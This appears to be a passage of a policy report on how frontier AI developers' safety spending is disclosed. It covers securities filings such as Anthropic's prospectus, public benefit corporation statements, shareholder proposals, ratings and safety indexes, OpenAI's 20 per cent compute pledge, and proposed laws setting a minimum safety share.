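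Outsiders could still use the new figures for rough estimates. If a survey of public profiles suggested that 5 per cent of the developer's researchers worked on safety, and those researchers earned average pay, their total pay would be about $100 million. At present, such a survey provides only a headcount.

Another recent change requires companies to disclose significant expenses for each business segment, a division whose results they report separately. The rule covers expenses that companies regularly give to their chief decision-maker, usually the chief executive, and include in the segment's reported profit or loss. A safety budget could qualify if it were large and the chief executive received it regularly. A weekly table of compute shares probably would not, because a share of compute is not an expense.

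### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, which contains the prospectus, on 1 June 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the submission in a short notice that gave no price or number of shares. Reuters saw a draft in September. The Indian Express, drawing on Reuters' report, wrote that Anthropic had not disclosed how much it spent on safety research and described the returns on its safety investments as unclear. The draft also warned that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers.

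These warnings present safety research as a business risk because it may use scarce resources without earning a return. They would be equally true if Anthropic spent 2 per cent of its budget on safety or 20 per cent. A reader who worries instead that model development will take the resources safety needs learns that the two compete, but not how much each receives.

The public version of 26 October still seems to give no figure for safety spending. The Indian Express reports its figures for compute, losses and customers, and describes how safeguards can delay new models, but does not mention a safety research budget. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) lists what the amendment of 2 November filled in, chiefly the third-quarter results and a table of contractual obligations, and what it left blank, such as the price range. Neither list includes safety spending. Press and legal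 coverage could have missed a figure in such a long filing, but reporters would probably have mentioned a safety budget from Anthropic.

The filing does give figures on several related subjects. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports a $200 million commitment to work with governments on AI's economic and social effects. thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, found that it gives a total of about 5,300 employees.

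| Subject | Figure | Reported by | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | The Indian Express | How much served safety work |
| Employees, September 2026 | About 5,300 | thezvi | How many worked on safety |
| Delay to training a new model, to protect it better against theft | More than a month | The Indian Express | What the delay cost |
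| Revenue from customers later found to have broken Anthropic's rules, first nine months of 2026 | 5–7 per cent | The Indian Express | What enforcement costs |
| Study of economic and social effects | $200 million | Hindustan Times | Technical safety research, which is separate |

The revenue figure is the most useful of these for judging what safety might cost Anthropic. Nine-month revenue was $33.24 billion, so between about $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion came from customers who were breaking the rules. Anthropic expects that proportion to fall as enforcement improves, which means giving up income. The delay to the new model may also have been expensive, because the company relies on frequent releases to attract customers. Neither cost would appear in a safety research budget.

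Other warnings don't include amounts. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes one that dangerous abilities found after release could force Anthropic to withdraw or retrain models "at significant expense". Rijo reports that the November amendment added that Anthropic may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, and explains that this would trigger extra safety rules. If those rules cost enough to affect results, that disclosure would belong in management's discussion.

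Commentators disagree about what the prospectus shows about Anthropic's priorities. thezvi argues that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company, and that the prospectus makes slowing down depend on the rest of the industry. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. A safety budget would help test both readings. Without one, investors have Anthropic's assurance that it does all it can to reduce the risks, followed by the caveat, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful".

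The SEC's review of the prospectus could have led Anthropic to disclose how much it spends on safety. The National Law Review explains that SEC staff may ask a company to substantiate claims about its business or to add financial information. It also says that the obligations table stayed blank through five confidential amendments before Anthropic filled it in with about $320 billion of obligations. The staff could similarly ask a company that advertises its commitment to safety how much it spends on it. The SEC normally publishes its letters to a company no earlier than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, and those letters may show whether the staff asked Anthropic about its safety spending.

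### Companies that have not listed

By the end of June 2026, before its listing, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion without publishing regular accounts, considerably more than the offering brought in. American law allows this because a company does not have to register a sale of securities with the SEC if an exemption applies. The most important exemption, Rule 506 of Regulation D, lets a company raise unlimited sums from accredited investors, who are mainly institutions and wealthy individuals. The company must file a short notice with the amount and a few other details, but it does not have to publish its results.

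A private company also becomes subject to public reporting if it has more than $10 million in assets and one class of its shares has either 2,000 holders or 500 holders who are not accredited investors. The count excludes employees who received their shares as pay under exempt schemes, so a developer with thousands of employee shareholders can remain below these thresholds.

Large investors in a private round can negotiate for information, including a safety budget, and keep it confidential. Everyone else depends on leaks and voluntary statements. The exemptions for private offerings are based on the assumption that wealthy investors can protect themselves. That may be true, but it doesn't help people outside the company who bear the risk of an accident.

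OpenAI submitted its own confidential draft in June 2026, and in September The Indian Express described it as still preparing to go public. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its registration statement and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Anthropic published its filing 24 days before its shares began trading, after almost five months of confidential review. OpenAI could therefore keep its accounts private until shortly before a sale, and if it abandoned the sale, it might never have to publish them.

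Because drafts are published, readers can compare the versions and see whether a company removed a safety figure.

### Safety spending inside larger groups

Other frontier developers belong to groups that already publish detailed accounts, but those accounts may not show an AI unit's costs separately. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported $49.3 billion of R&D spending in 2024 for everything from search to self-driving cars. A safety programme costing $500 million would have been about 1 per cent of that. Alphabet reports much of the cost of developing its general AI models outside its business segments, in a central category that includes other shared expenses.

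Meta reports one segment for its apps and another for virtual reality and related devices, so neither isolates its frontier AI work. Microsoft develops and uses AI in all three of its segments. SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, owns SpaceXAI alongside its rocket and satellite businesses. If SpaceX reports its AI results separately, readers will have a better total for comparison, but they will still need to know how much of it goes to safety.

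Materiality makes the problem worse because the test applies to the whole company. A $200 million safety budget might be important to shareholders in an independent developer with $2 billion of expenses, but not to shareholders in a corporate group with $200 billion. If both companies halved that budget, only the independent developer would probably have to tell investors, even if the group's models were more dangerous.

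Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their prospectuses report R&D costs in some detail. In 2024, Zhipu's R&D costs were about 2.2 billion yuan, with computing services as the largest part, and MiniMax's were about $189 million. Because both companies mainly develop AI models, these totals show the cost of AI development much more clearly than a conglomerate's R&D budget does. But the prospectuses again divide costs by type, so computing used for safety testing falls into the same category as computing used for training.

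Hong Kong's exchange also has a special listing route for technology companies, under which a company that already earns substantial revenue must devote at least 15 per cent of its operating spending to R&D. An exchange can therefore require a proportion of spending as well as an amount. Accountants have had a definition of R&D for decades, but a similar rule for safety would need a definition of safety work that auditors could apply.

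### The statement that a public benefit corporation owes

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests, the company's stated public purpose, and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's operating company has the same legal form.

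At least every two years, such a corporation must give its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its purpose. Delaware law requires the statement to contain:

- the objectives that the board has set for promoting the public benefit;
- the standards that the board has adopted to measure progress;
- objective factual information, based on those standards, about the company's success;
- an assessment of that success.

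The board chooses the standards, so it decides whether the company must report on safety spending. If Anthropic's directors adopted the safety share of research compute as a standard, the company would have to report facts about it in the next statement. If they chose published research or safety test results instead, the company could comply without disclosing anything about resources. The law does not require an outside auditor, although a company's certificate of incorporation or bylaws can.

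Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* goes beyond the legal minimum because it is public and annual. A spending figure in its AI safety chapter would let readers compare the money spent with the work it produced. Unlike a prospectus, a public benefit statement is also supposed to address people who own no shares, so a safety budget belongs there whether or not it affects the share price.

Shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests only if they together own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, 2 per cent of the company was worth about $22 billion, so the listing lowered the threshold to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares. Winning would still be hard, because directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable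 that no sensible person would approve it. A court would be unlikely to find that a 6 per cent safety share fails that test and a 12 per cent share passes.

Anthropic's board could demand the safety spending figures itself. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The directors can review the safety budget at any meeting, but nothing in the trust's role obliges them to publish it.

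### Liability for misleading safety claims

Securities law punishes false statements more heavily than silence. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue if a registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the rules required, without showing that the company meant to deceive them. Rule 10b-5, which applies after the listing and to private sales, prohibits materially misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities, which can include statements in a blog post. It requires proof that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it.

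In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not support a claim for a misleading statement under Rule 10b-5, though a half-truth can. A developer that never mentions safety spending is therefore fairly secure from such a claim, but one that announces it has "doubled our investment in safety" may face one if it merely moved existing product engineers into a safety department without disclosing it.

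Precise claims carry the most risk. A statement that a fifth of research compute goes to safety is false if the true share is 6 per cent, but courts often dismiss phrases such as "deeply committed to safety" as too vague for an investor to rely on. Dario Amodei's message on the day of the listing falls between these. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as promising to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as confidence in their safety requires. He also said that the company would have to direct its talent towards checking its systems "even more so than it has already". To check whether that happened, an investor would need to know how many people do this work now.

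The possible damages far exceed the state penalties for false safety statements. If a falsehood in Anthropic's registration statement caused the shares to fall 10 per cent below the offer price, the loss on the $81.3 billion offering would be about $8.1 billion, while California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. But Section 11 covers only losses below the offer price. The shares opened at $111.50 and would have to fall by about a quarter from there before investors could recover anything under Section 11.

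Investors who sue must also show a financial loss. If a company exaggerated its safety budget and the share price did not react when the truth came out, they would have little to claim. The SEC does not need to prove a loss. In 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. It could pursue an invented safety budget on similar grounds if the figure was material.

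Consumer law covers claims that investors might ignore. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, whether or not those companies have sold shares to the public. The Indian Express, citing the prospectus, reports that the Commission sent Anthropic a formal demand in October 2026 for information on consumer protection and the safety and security of its products. If a developer claimed a false safety budget to win customers, the Commission could investigate the claim and require the records behind it.

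## Shareholder proposals, investor requests and ratings

Shareholders can ask a company for figures on safety investment that securities law does not require it to disclose. In the United States, they can put the request to a vote at the annual meeting. The result is usually advisory, but *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) notes that companies can feel pressure to take such proposals seriously. Large investors can also publish what they expect of companies, and outside organisations can grade developers on what they disclose.

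### How a shareholder proposal works

Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a qualifying shareholder can make a listed company include a proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends shareholders before a vote. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that this spares the shareholder from preparing and distributing separate voting materials. To qualify, a shareholder must have held shares worth $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year.

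These holding periods delay proposals at newly listed companies. Someone who bought Anthropic shares when they began trading in November 2026 can't file a proposal before November 2027. OpenAI's investors can't use the rule while the company remains private. A proposal about Google DeepMind has to go to its parent, Alphabet.

A company may exclude a proposal that concerns its "ordinary business", such as hiring, product choices or research budgets, because managers are supposed to decide these matters. Proposals that raise a significant policy issue are exempt, as long as they do not try to micromanage the company. Under guidance from February 2025, SEC staff consider whether the issue is significant for the particular company, rather than for society in general.

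A proposal that Alphabet move 10 per cent of its research compute to safety would probably count as micromanagement. A proposal that it publish its safety share and number of full-time safety staff each year would be easier to defend, because managers would still decide how much to spend. Alphabet could object that research budgets are ordinary business, and the filer would answer that severe risks from AI are a significant policy issue for one of the largest developers. A company may also exclude a proposal that it has already substantially implemented, and Anthropic might argue that it has done so by publishing its compute share.

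### The SEC's withdrawal from disputes

Companies used to ask SEC staff for a "no-action" letter before excluding a proposal. Jones Day's *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process For 2026 Proxy Season* (2025) explains that they typically excluded it only if the staff agreed or, rarely, if a court ruled in their favour.

On 17 November 2025, the staff stopped reviewing these requests for the coming season, except where a company argued that a proposal was improper under state law. A company could still obtain a letter saying that the staff did not object if it stated without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. The staff would rely only on that statement.

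The SEC's staff ended this arrangement too on 14 August 2026, in the *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). Companies must still give notice when they exclude a proposal, but the staff will no longer respond. A filer who disputes an exclusion must persuade the company or sue. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Fully Withdraws from Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal No-Action Process* (2026) quotes SEC chair Paul Atkins, who concluded in July that the staff's role between companies and filers was "unnecessary".

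On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. It argues in its fact sheet *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule exceeds its legal authority and forces it to make judgments about state law. State law and each company's governing documents would instead determine whether a proposal goes on the ballot. If they gave a filer no right to include a proposal, the filer could still present it at the meeting but would generally have to pay to seek votes independently.

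A related change would help companies defeat proposals that they leave off the ballot. According to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026), a company could cast votes on these proposals for shareholders who had given it their proxies, even if the filer had run its own full campaign. Shareholders could tick a box to prevent this, but many small investors would probably overlook it.

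Supporters of SEC Rule 14a-8 want the SEC to keep it and restore staff review. EIN Presswire's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* argues that the rule balances the interests of companies, filers and voting shareholders, and that suspending staff review has led to more litigation. It also proposes giving companies and filers two weeks to negotiate before the staff step in. The loss of staff review hurts small filers most, because a filer with $2,000 of shares can afford to negotiate but probably not to sue.

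### AI proposals from 2024 to 2026

Investors have filed many proposals about AI at large technology companies. The ones described here asked for reports on risks or for better oversight, and none asked a company to disclose a safety budget, a safety headcount or a compute figure.

In 2024, the investment firm Arjuna Capital led a shareholder proposal requesting that Meta report annually on the risks of AI-generated misinformation to the company and the public, the steps it planned to take, and how it would measure whether they worked. Fortune (2024) reports that Meta urged shareholders to reject the proposal, citing its "five pillars of Responsible AI" and its investments in safety and security. The proposal did not include a request to disclose the size of those investments.

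A year later, NLPC (2025), a conservative campaign group, presented a proposal asking Alphabet for an annual report on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly to develop AI. Alphabet's board opposed the proposal, which won 12.37 per cent of the vote, according to an entry in the database of PRI, a network of responsible investors (*Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*). A similar proposal at Meta won 9.93 per cent (PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*).

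The 2026 proposals at Alphabet dealt more with who is responsible for AI. SHARE (2026), a Canadian shareholder organisation, filed one jointly with Parnassus Investments and PFA Pension. They wanted the charter of the board's audit committee to cover the responsible development and deployment of AI, because they believed Alphabet had eliminated clear board-level accountability for it. A committee with that duty could ask managers for a safety budget, but it would not have to publish the answer. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports another campaign, in which investors managing $1.15 trillion pressed Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services.

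Amazon's 2026 ballot included a proposal for more disclosure on how the company would reconcile AI's electricity demand with its climate commitments, according to Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026). The proposal is closer to a question about resources, but it concerns the energy AI uses rather than the effort put into making it safe.

The misinformation and data proposals let the company omit "proprietary or legally privileged information", which is standard in such requests. If a proposal on safety spending copied this wording, a developer could call its compute breakdown proprietary and publish a report with no numbers. A filer who wanted a figure would do better to name it in the request and ask for a percentage rather than an amount.

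Conditions have also become less favourable for shareholders who file proposals. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that the number of proposals on social issues at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell between 2024 and 2026. Insurance Journal attributes declining support for environmental proposals partly to a political backlash in the United States, and reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have pulled back.

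### Votes that founders control

Even a proposal that most other shareholders support can't pass at Meta if Mark Zuckerberg opposes it. Sustainable Investor reports that Meta has one class of shares with one vote each and another with ten votes each. Zuckerberg owned an estimated 13.5 per cent of the company's stock in 2024 but held more than 60 per cent of the votes. Alphabet also has shares with unequal voting rights.

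The published results therefore understate other shareholders' support for a proposal. If Zuckerberg cast 60 per cent of all votes on the data proposal at Meta, and cast them against it, the 9.93 per cent in favour was about a quarter of the remaining 40 per cent.

The same effect appeared at Shopify, a Canadian software company whose founder also has special voting rights. BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026) reports that 86.14 per cent of the vote went against a SHARE proposal that the company commit to respecting human rights when it uses AI. SHARE estimated that 26.7 per cent of independent shareholders supported it. Shopify's board had called the proposal a "solution in search of a problem" and accused SHARE of applying a generic template to very different companies.

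Support of this size can still allow a proposal to be resubmitted. A proposal voted on once needs at least 5 per cent of the vote to be eligible to return within the next three years. The threshold rises to 15 per cent after two votes and 25 per cent after three, so a filer at Meta may need well over half of the independent votes to resubmit a proposal. Amazon and Microsoft give each share one vote, so outside shareholders could win a majority there, although the board could still decline to follow an advisory vote.

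### What large investors ask for in writing

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, publishes its expectations of companies that develop or use AI. *Responsible artificial intelligence*, by its chief executive, Tangen, and its head of governance, Ihenacho, calls for accountable boards, transparent systems and robust risk management. It also calls for extra controls on systems that pose particularly severe risks, and for independent verification and regular audits of both AI systems and the processes for managing their risks.

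The Norwegian text mentions resources once, in a statement that boards will need "expertise and resources that are proportionate to the company's risk exposure and business model". Like the EU code, it ties resources to risk, but the resources it refers to are those the board needs for its own oversight. It contains no request for companies to report the size of their safety teams or budgets.

The International Corporate Governance Network, an investor body, has a similar list of expectations, which the law firm Hannes Snellman summarises as board oversight, responsible AI practices, risk management, transparency and explainability, and compliance with regulation. An investor could ask about safety staff under at least three of those headings, but none calls for a figure.

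Large investors have an advantage over small filers because companies will usually meet them in private. A fund could ask Alphabet how many people test its models and compare the answer with last year's. If Alphabet refused, the fund could vote against directors or sell its shares, but neither threat is strong when the founders control the vote and plenty of others want to buy the shares. Even if Alphabet did answer, it would do so in private, so the public would be no better informed.

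### ESG and credit ratings

ESG agencies score companies on environmental, social and governance issues and sell the results to investors. MSCI, one of the largest, grades companies from AAA to CCC against others in their industry, on issues that could affect them financially. For technology companies, these typically include data security, staff management and the quality of the board. A developer could score well on all of them with a very small safety team. Grading within an industry would also miss underinvestment shared by all developers, as would the AI Office's comparisons between them.

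Credit agencies such as Moody's and S&P judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all have rated bonds. A company that cuts $500 million of safety research has more cash to pay interest this year, but it may be more likely to face an accident, lawsuit or ban that makes repayment harder. Only a very large accident would threaten the bonds of a company with tens of billions of dollars in annual profit, so agencies have little reason to examine such a company's safety budget closely.

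Credit rating agencies could probably get a developer's safety spending figure if they wanted it, because companies usually pay for their own ratings and give the agency confidential forecasts. An agency could write that the developer's safety resources looked thin without publishing the amount. A developer that refused to provide the figure would risk higher borrowing costs.

### The AI Safety Index

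Independent scorecards address safety more directly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collects evidence from public documents and a company survey. Seven outside experts then assign the grades, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

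None of the 37 indicators measures safety staff, budget or compute. The closest cover published safety research, support for outside researchers and risk governance. Staffing can still influence the experts' assessments. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and the report recommends that xAI build one.

The survey asks each company to name its technical safety teams, describe their work and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once. It also asks them to separate immediate product safety, such as filters against misuse, from long-term research. These instructions deal sensibly with double counting and one of the main classification problems.

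Only one company gave a number:

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Answer on technical safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Names four areas of research "and more"; no number |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Names two leaders and eight subteams or projects; no number |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Returned the survey; no answer shown |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Names its teams; no number |
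| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | "10+", working on immediate product safety |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | Did not return the survey |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Did not return the survey |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Did not return the survey |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Did not return the survey |

Z.ai's answer is vague, since "10+" could mean 11 people or 60. Answering gave the company no obvious advantage. It finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which returned nothing, while Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their numbers and came first and second. This does not show that the experts ignored the answers, because the grades cover much more than staffing, but a company looking at the table would see little reason to count its staff.

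OpenAI did give amounts elsewhere in the survey, but, as in its answers to the OECD, they were for work outside the company. It cited its foundation's initial commitment of $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion to be invested within a year. It also mentioned a $2 million grant programme for research on AI and mental health.

Returning the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If an expert weighted the ten equally, moving from an F to an A on this indicator would raise the area's score by 0.4 points and the overall score by about 0.07. A company can also return the survey but skip the question about staff, as Google DeepMind appears to have done.

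The institute chose indicators for which meaningful evidence exists, and explains that it can't assess investment in the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. This is a reasonable way to build a fair index, but if every company keeps a figure secret, that figure never becomes an indicator and no company loses marks for withholding it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

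Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to measuring safety investment. It gives a developer one point for each of 100 indicators that it discloses adequately. The 2025 edition includes indicators on how a developer divides compute among its teams and how it organises its staff. A developer with separate safety teams that answered both in full would reveal much about the share of its resources that goes to safety. However, the index focuses on each developer's flagship model, so the answers might not cover long-term research.

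Developers can easily forgo those two points when 98 others are available. They have also become less open in general. Their average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, although Stanford also changed the indicators between those editions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a separate survey of the field, likewise finds that frontier labs "are disclosing less".

### When a company declines

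Companies seldom explain why they leave out a safety figure, and they give more general reasons for rejecting proposals and surveys. Meta said it was already doing the work. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the institute's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so some questions about controlling access may fit it badly. The objection is much weaker for a safety headcount, which a company can report regardless of how it releases its models.

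Shareholders, investors and raters can each do something about a refusal, but none of them can compel an answer:

| Who asks | Response to a refusal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder with a proposal | Hold a public vote and file again | Advisory result; founder control; the SEC may abolish the rule |
| Large investor | Vote against directors or sell shares | Other buyers; answers often stay private |
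| ESG agency | Lower the score | Safety investment is not a standard topic |
| Credit agency | Lower or withdraw the rating | Concerned only with repayment |
| Independent scorecard | Publish the blank answer and lower the grade | No money or votes at stake |

Scorecards could put more pressure on companies with little extra work. The Future of Life Institute already asks companies for their number of safety staff, so it could make the answer an indicator and give no credit to companies that don't respond. But a company with a large, undisclosed safety team would then score the same as one with no team. The institute could avoid this by grading disclosure separately from team size, and a company could then raise a low disclosure mark by publishing one number.

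## Proposals for a minimum safety share

A minimum safety share would require AI developers to spend at least a set percentage on safety, whereas investors and scorecard publishers can only ask them what they spend. The idea gained attention in 2023 through a promise from OpenAI and an appeal by well-known scientists. Proposals to write it into law followed in 2026.

### One third of research budgets

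In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to give at least one third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. A revised version, published in *Science* in May 2024, repeated the call. Also in October 2023, at a meeting at Ditchley Park in England, Bengio and other scientists from China and the West asked leading developers to commit to spending the same minimum share.

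Bengio and his co-authors estimated in *Science* that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety, and they wanted funding for safety to be comparable to funding for capabilities. The proposed share is better read as a statement of priority than as an estimate of need, because they did not calculate it from what the research would cost.

Including "ethical use" also makes the target easier to reach, because a company could count work on fairness and privacy, as Google did when it cited more than 300 papers on "responsible AI" to the OECD. Total AI R&D spending is just as uncertain, because groups such as Alphabet publish their R&D spending without separating out AI. If a company claimed to have reached one third, the public would have to trust its figures for both safety spending and the total.

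### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

OpenAI had made its promise in July 2023, when it announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company gave the team four years and said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received the promised 20 per cent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. They also said OpenAI had never clearly explained how it would calculate the figure. Leike's statement supports part of this account, but neither he nor *Fortune*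 published compute records showing the size of the shortfall.

On 22 July 2024, five US senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked whether the company planned to honour the commitment, what steps it was taking and, if it did not plan to, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. OpenAI replied that it was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. It did not say what percentage it was using, and the senators' letter, unlike a subpoena, did not oblige it to.

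The reply also changed the promise. Suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and that its capacity then quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's compute spending has done. A fifth of the original capacity would be 20 units, or 5 per cent of the total after one year and about 0.3 per cent after three. A fifth of current capacity would be 80 units after one year and 1,280 after three. If the 2024 wording refers to current capacity, it commits OpenAI to far more compute, but the company can count safety efforts by any team, including work on ordinary products.

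Even the original wording allows several readings. OpenAI could have given the team a fifth of the 2023 capacity in each of the four years. It could also have treated the compute as a single stock and handed over a fifth of it in instalments, for example 5 per cent of the stock each year, or almost nothing until the last year. If it had left most of the compute until the last year, the team could have had almost none in May 2024 without OpenAI having broken its commitment.

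To check the pledge, an outsider therefore needed to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, whether that included chips it had ordered but not received, how it would spread the 20 per cent over time, and which jobs it counted. OpenAI published none of this. The team's members could see that they were short of chips, but without the total and the schedule they could not have worked out the percentage either.

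### The Frontier AI Safety Act

In October 2026, California state senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, announced a bill that would turn this kind of promise into law. According to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, the Frontier AI Safety Act would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification. No law in force combines these three requirements for frontier developers.

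The bill has no known public text. KALW's report gives no percentage, definitions, coverage threshold or bill number, and names no supporters or opponents other than Becker. Its headline says that he is about to introduce the bill, but the article says that he already had. The headline is probably right, because the Legislature was not sitting. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who promised at a hearing on 27 October that lawmakers would put forward a package of AI bills "as soon as we are back in session".

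Becker justified the bill by comparing AI to an aeroplane that might have a 10 per cent chance of crashing. This comparison supports doing more safety research but does not establish how much more. He was hosting a two-day forum with AI experts on what safety research exists and what is missing, so the required percentage may still have been undecided.

The phrase "a percentage of their research" leaves open the most important choice, which is whether to measure staff, spending or compute. A hypothetical developer has 1,000 researchers, 120 of them in safety teams. It spends $10 billion a year on R&D, including $700 million on safety, and gives safety 6 per cent of its R&D compute. It would meet a 10 per cent minimum on headcount (12 per cent) but not on spending (7 per cent) or compute (6 per cent). If the law let each company choose its measure, this developer would choose headcount and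 make no changes.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the required percentage. To meet the spending requirement, the hypothetical developer would have to move another $300 million a year into safety. If Becker copied SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation and a court counted each year as one violation, the company would save $299 million a year by paying the fine instead. A penalty tied to the shortfall, or to revenue as in the EU, would remove that incentive.

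California has begun to build a system of auditors who could do the verification. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes two recent laws. SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of government-credentialed verification organisations, and the state must set the criteria for them by 1 May 2027. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI to register from 2029 and meet standards of independence and reporting. Neither law requires developers to be audited, so Becker's bill would have to add that requirement.

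Auditors also have to be more precise under a minimum than under a disclosure requirement, because a small difference can decide whether a company has broken the law. An auditor who sampled computing jobs would need to classify about 14,000 of them correctly to distinguish a share of 9.5 per cent from the required 10. The Legislature could avoid many disputes over small shortfalls by averaging the share over a year and setting a margin within which a company must explain the shortfall but is not fined.

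Becker's bill depends on people who have not yet taken a public position on it. Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for California's AI law on 18 November 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists baseline state standards, independent testing, emergency shutdowns and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, but does not mention a minimum safety share. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor would decide whether to sign the bill. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would take effect in 2028 unless two thirds of legislators voted to make it urgent.

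Federal law could still block a state minimum. Moses expects any binding safety requirement to meet federal resistance, since a Justice Department task force already targets California's AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would probably have barred a state minimum too. Politico reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the act to override only less stringent state laws (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A state minimum would be stricter than a federal law without one, so it might survive that version, but Trahan's Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

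If California passed the bill, other states might copy it. Becker hopes they will copy the state's AI laws in general, according to *Becker helps lead the way for AI controls* on his official website.

### A minimum that companies meet by publishing

The AI Futures Project made a more detailed proposal in *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026, shortly after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had asked the US government to help build the means to slow automated AI research. Under one of the paper's several options, developers would use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. They could use the rest, at most 5 per cent, to make models more capable.

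Any minimum safety share is hard to enforce because some research serves both safety and capability. The group therefore proposes making it unprofitable to misuse the compute set aside for safety. A company that spent this compute on capability research would have to publish the results, so it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. An auditor would mainly need to check that the company had published the work.

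The safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to be acceptable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish all the code and the results of every job run on this compute, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask third-party auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and ensure that any advance in capabilities became public. Once the arrangement produced safety research without much capability research, the government would raise the minimum to about 25 per cent.

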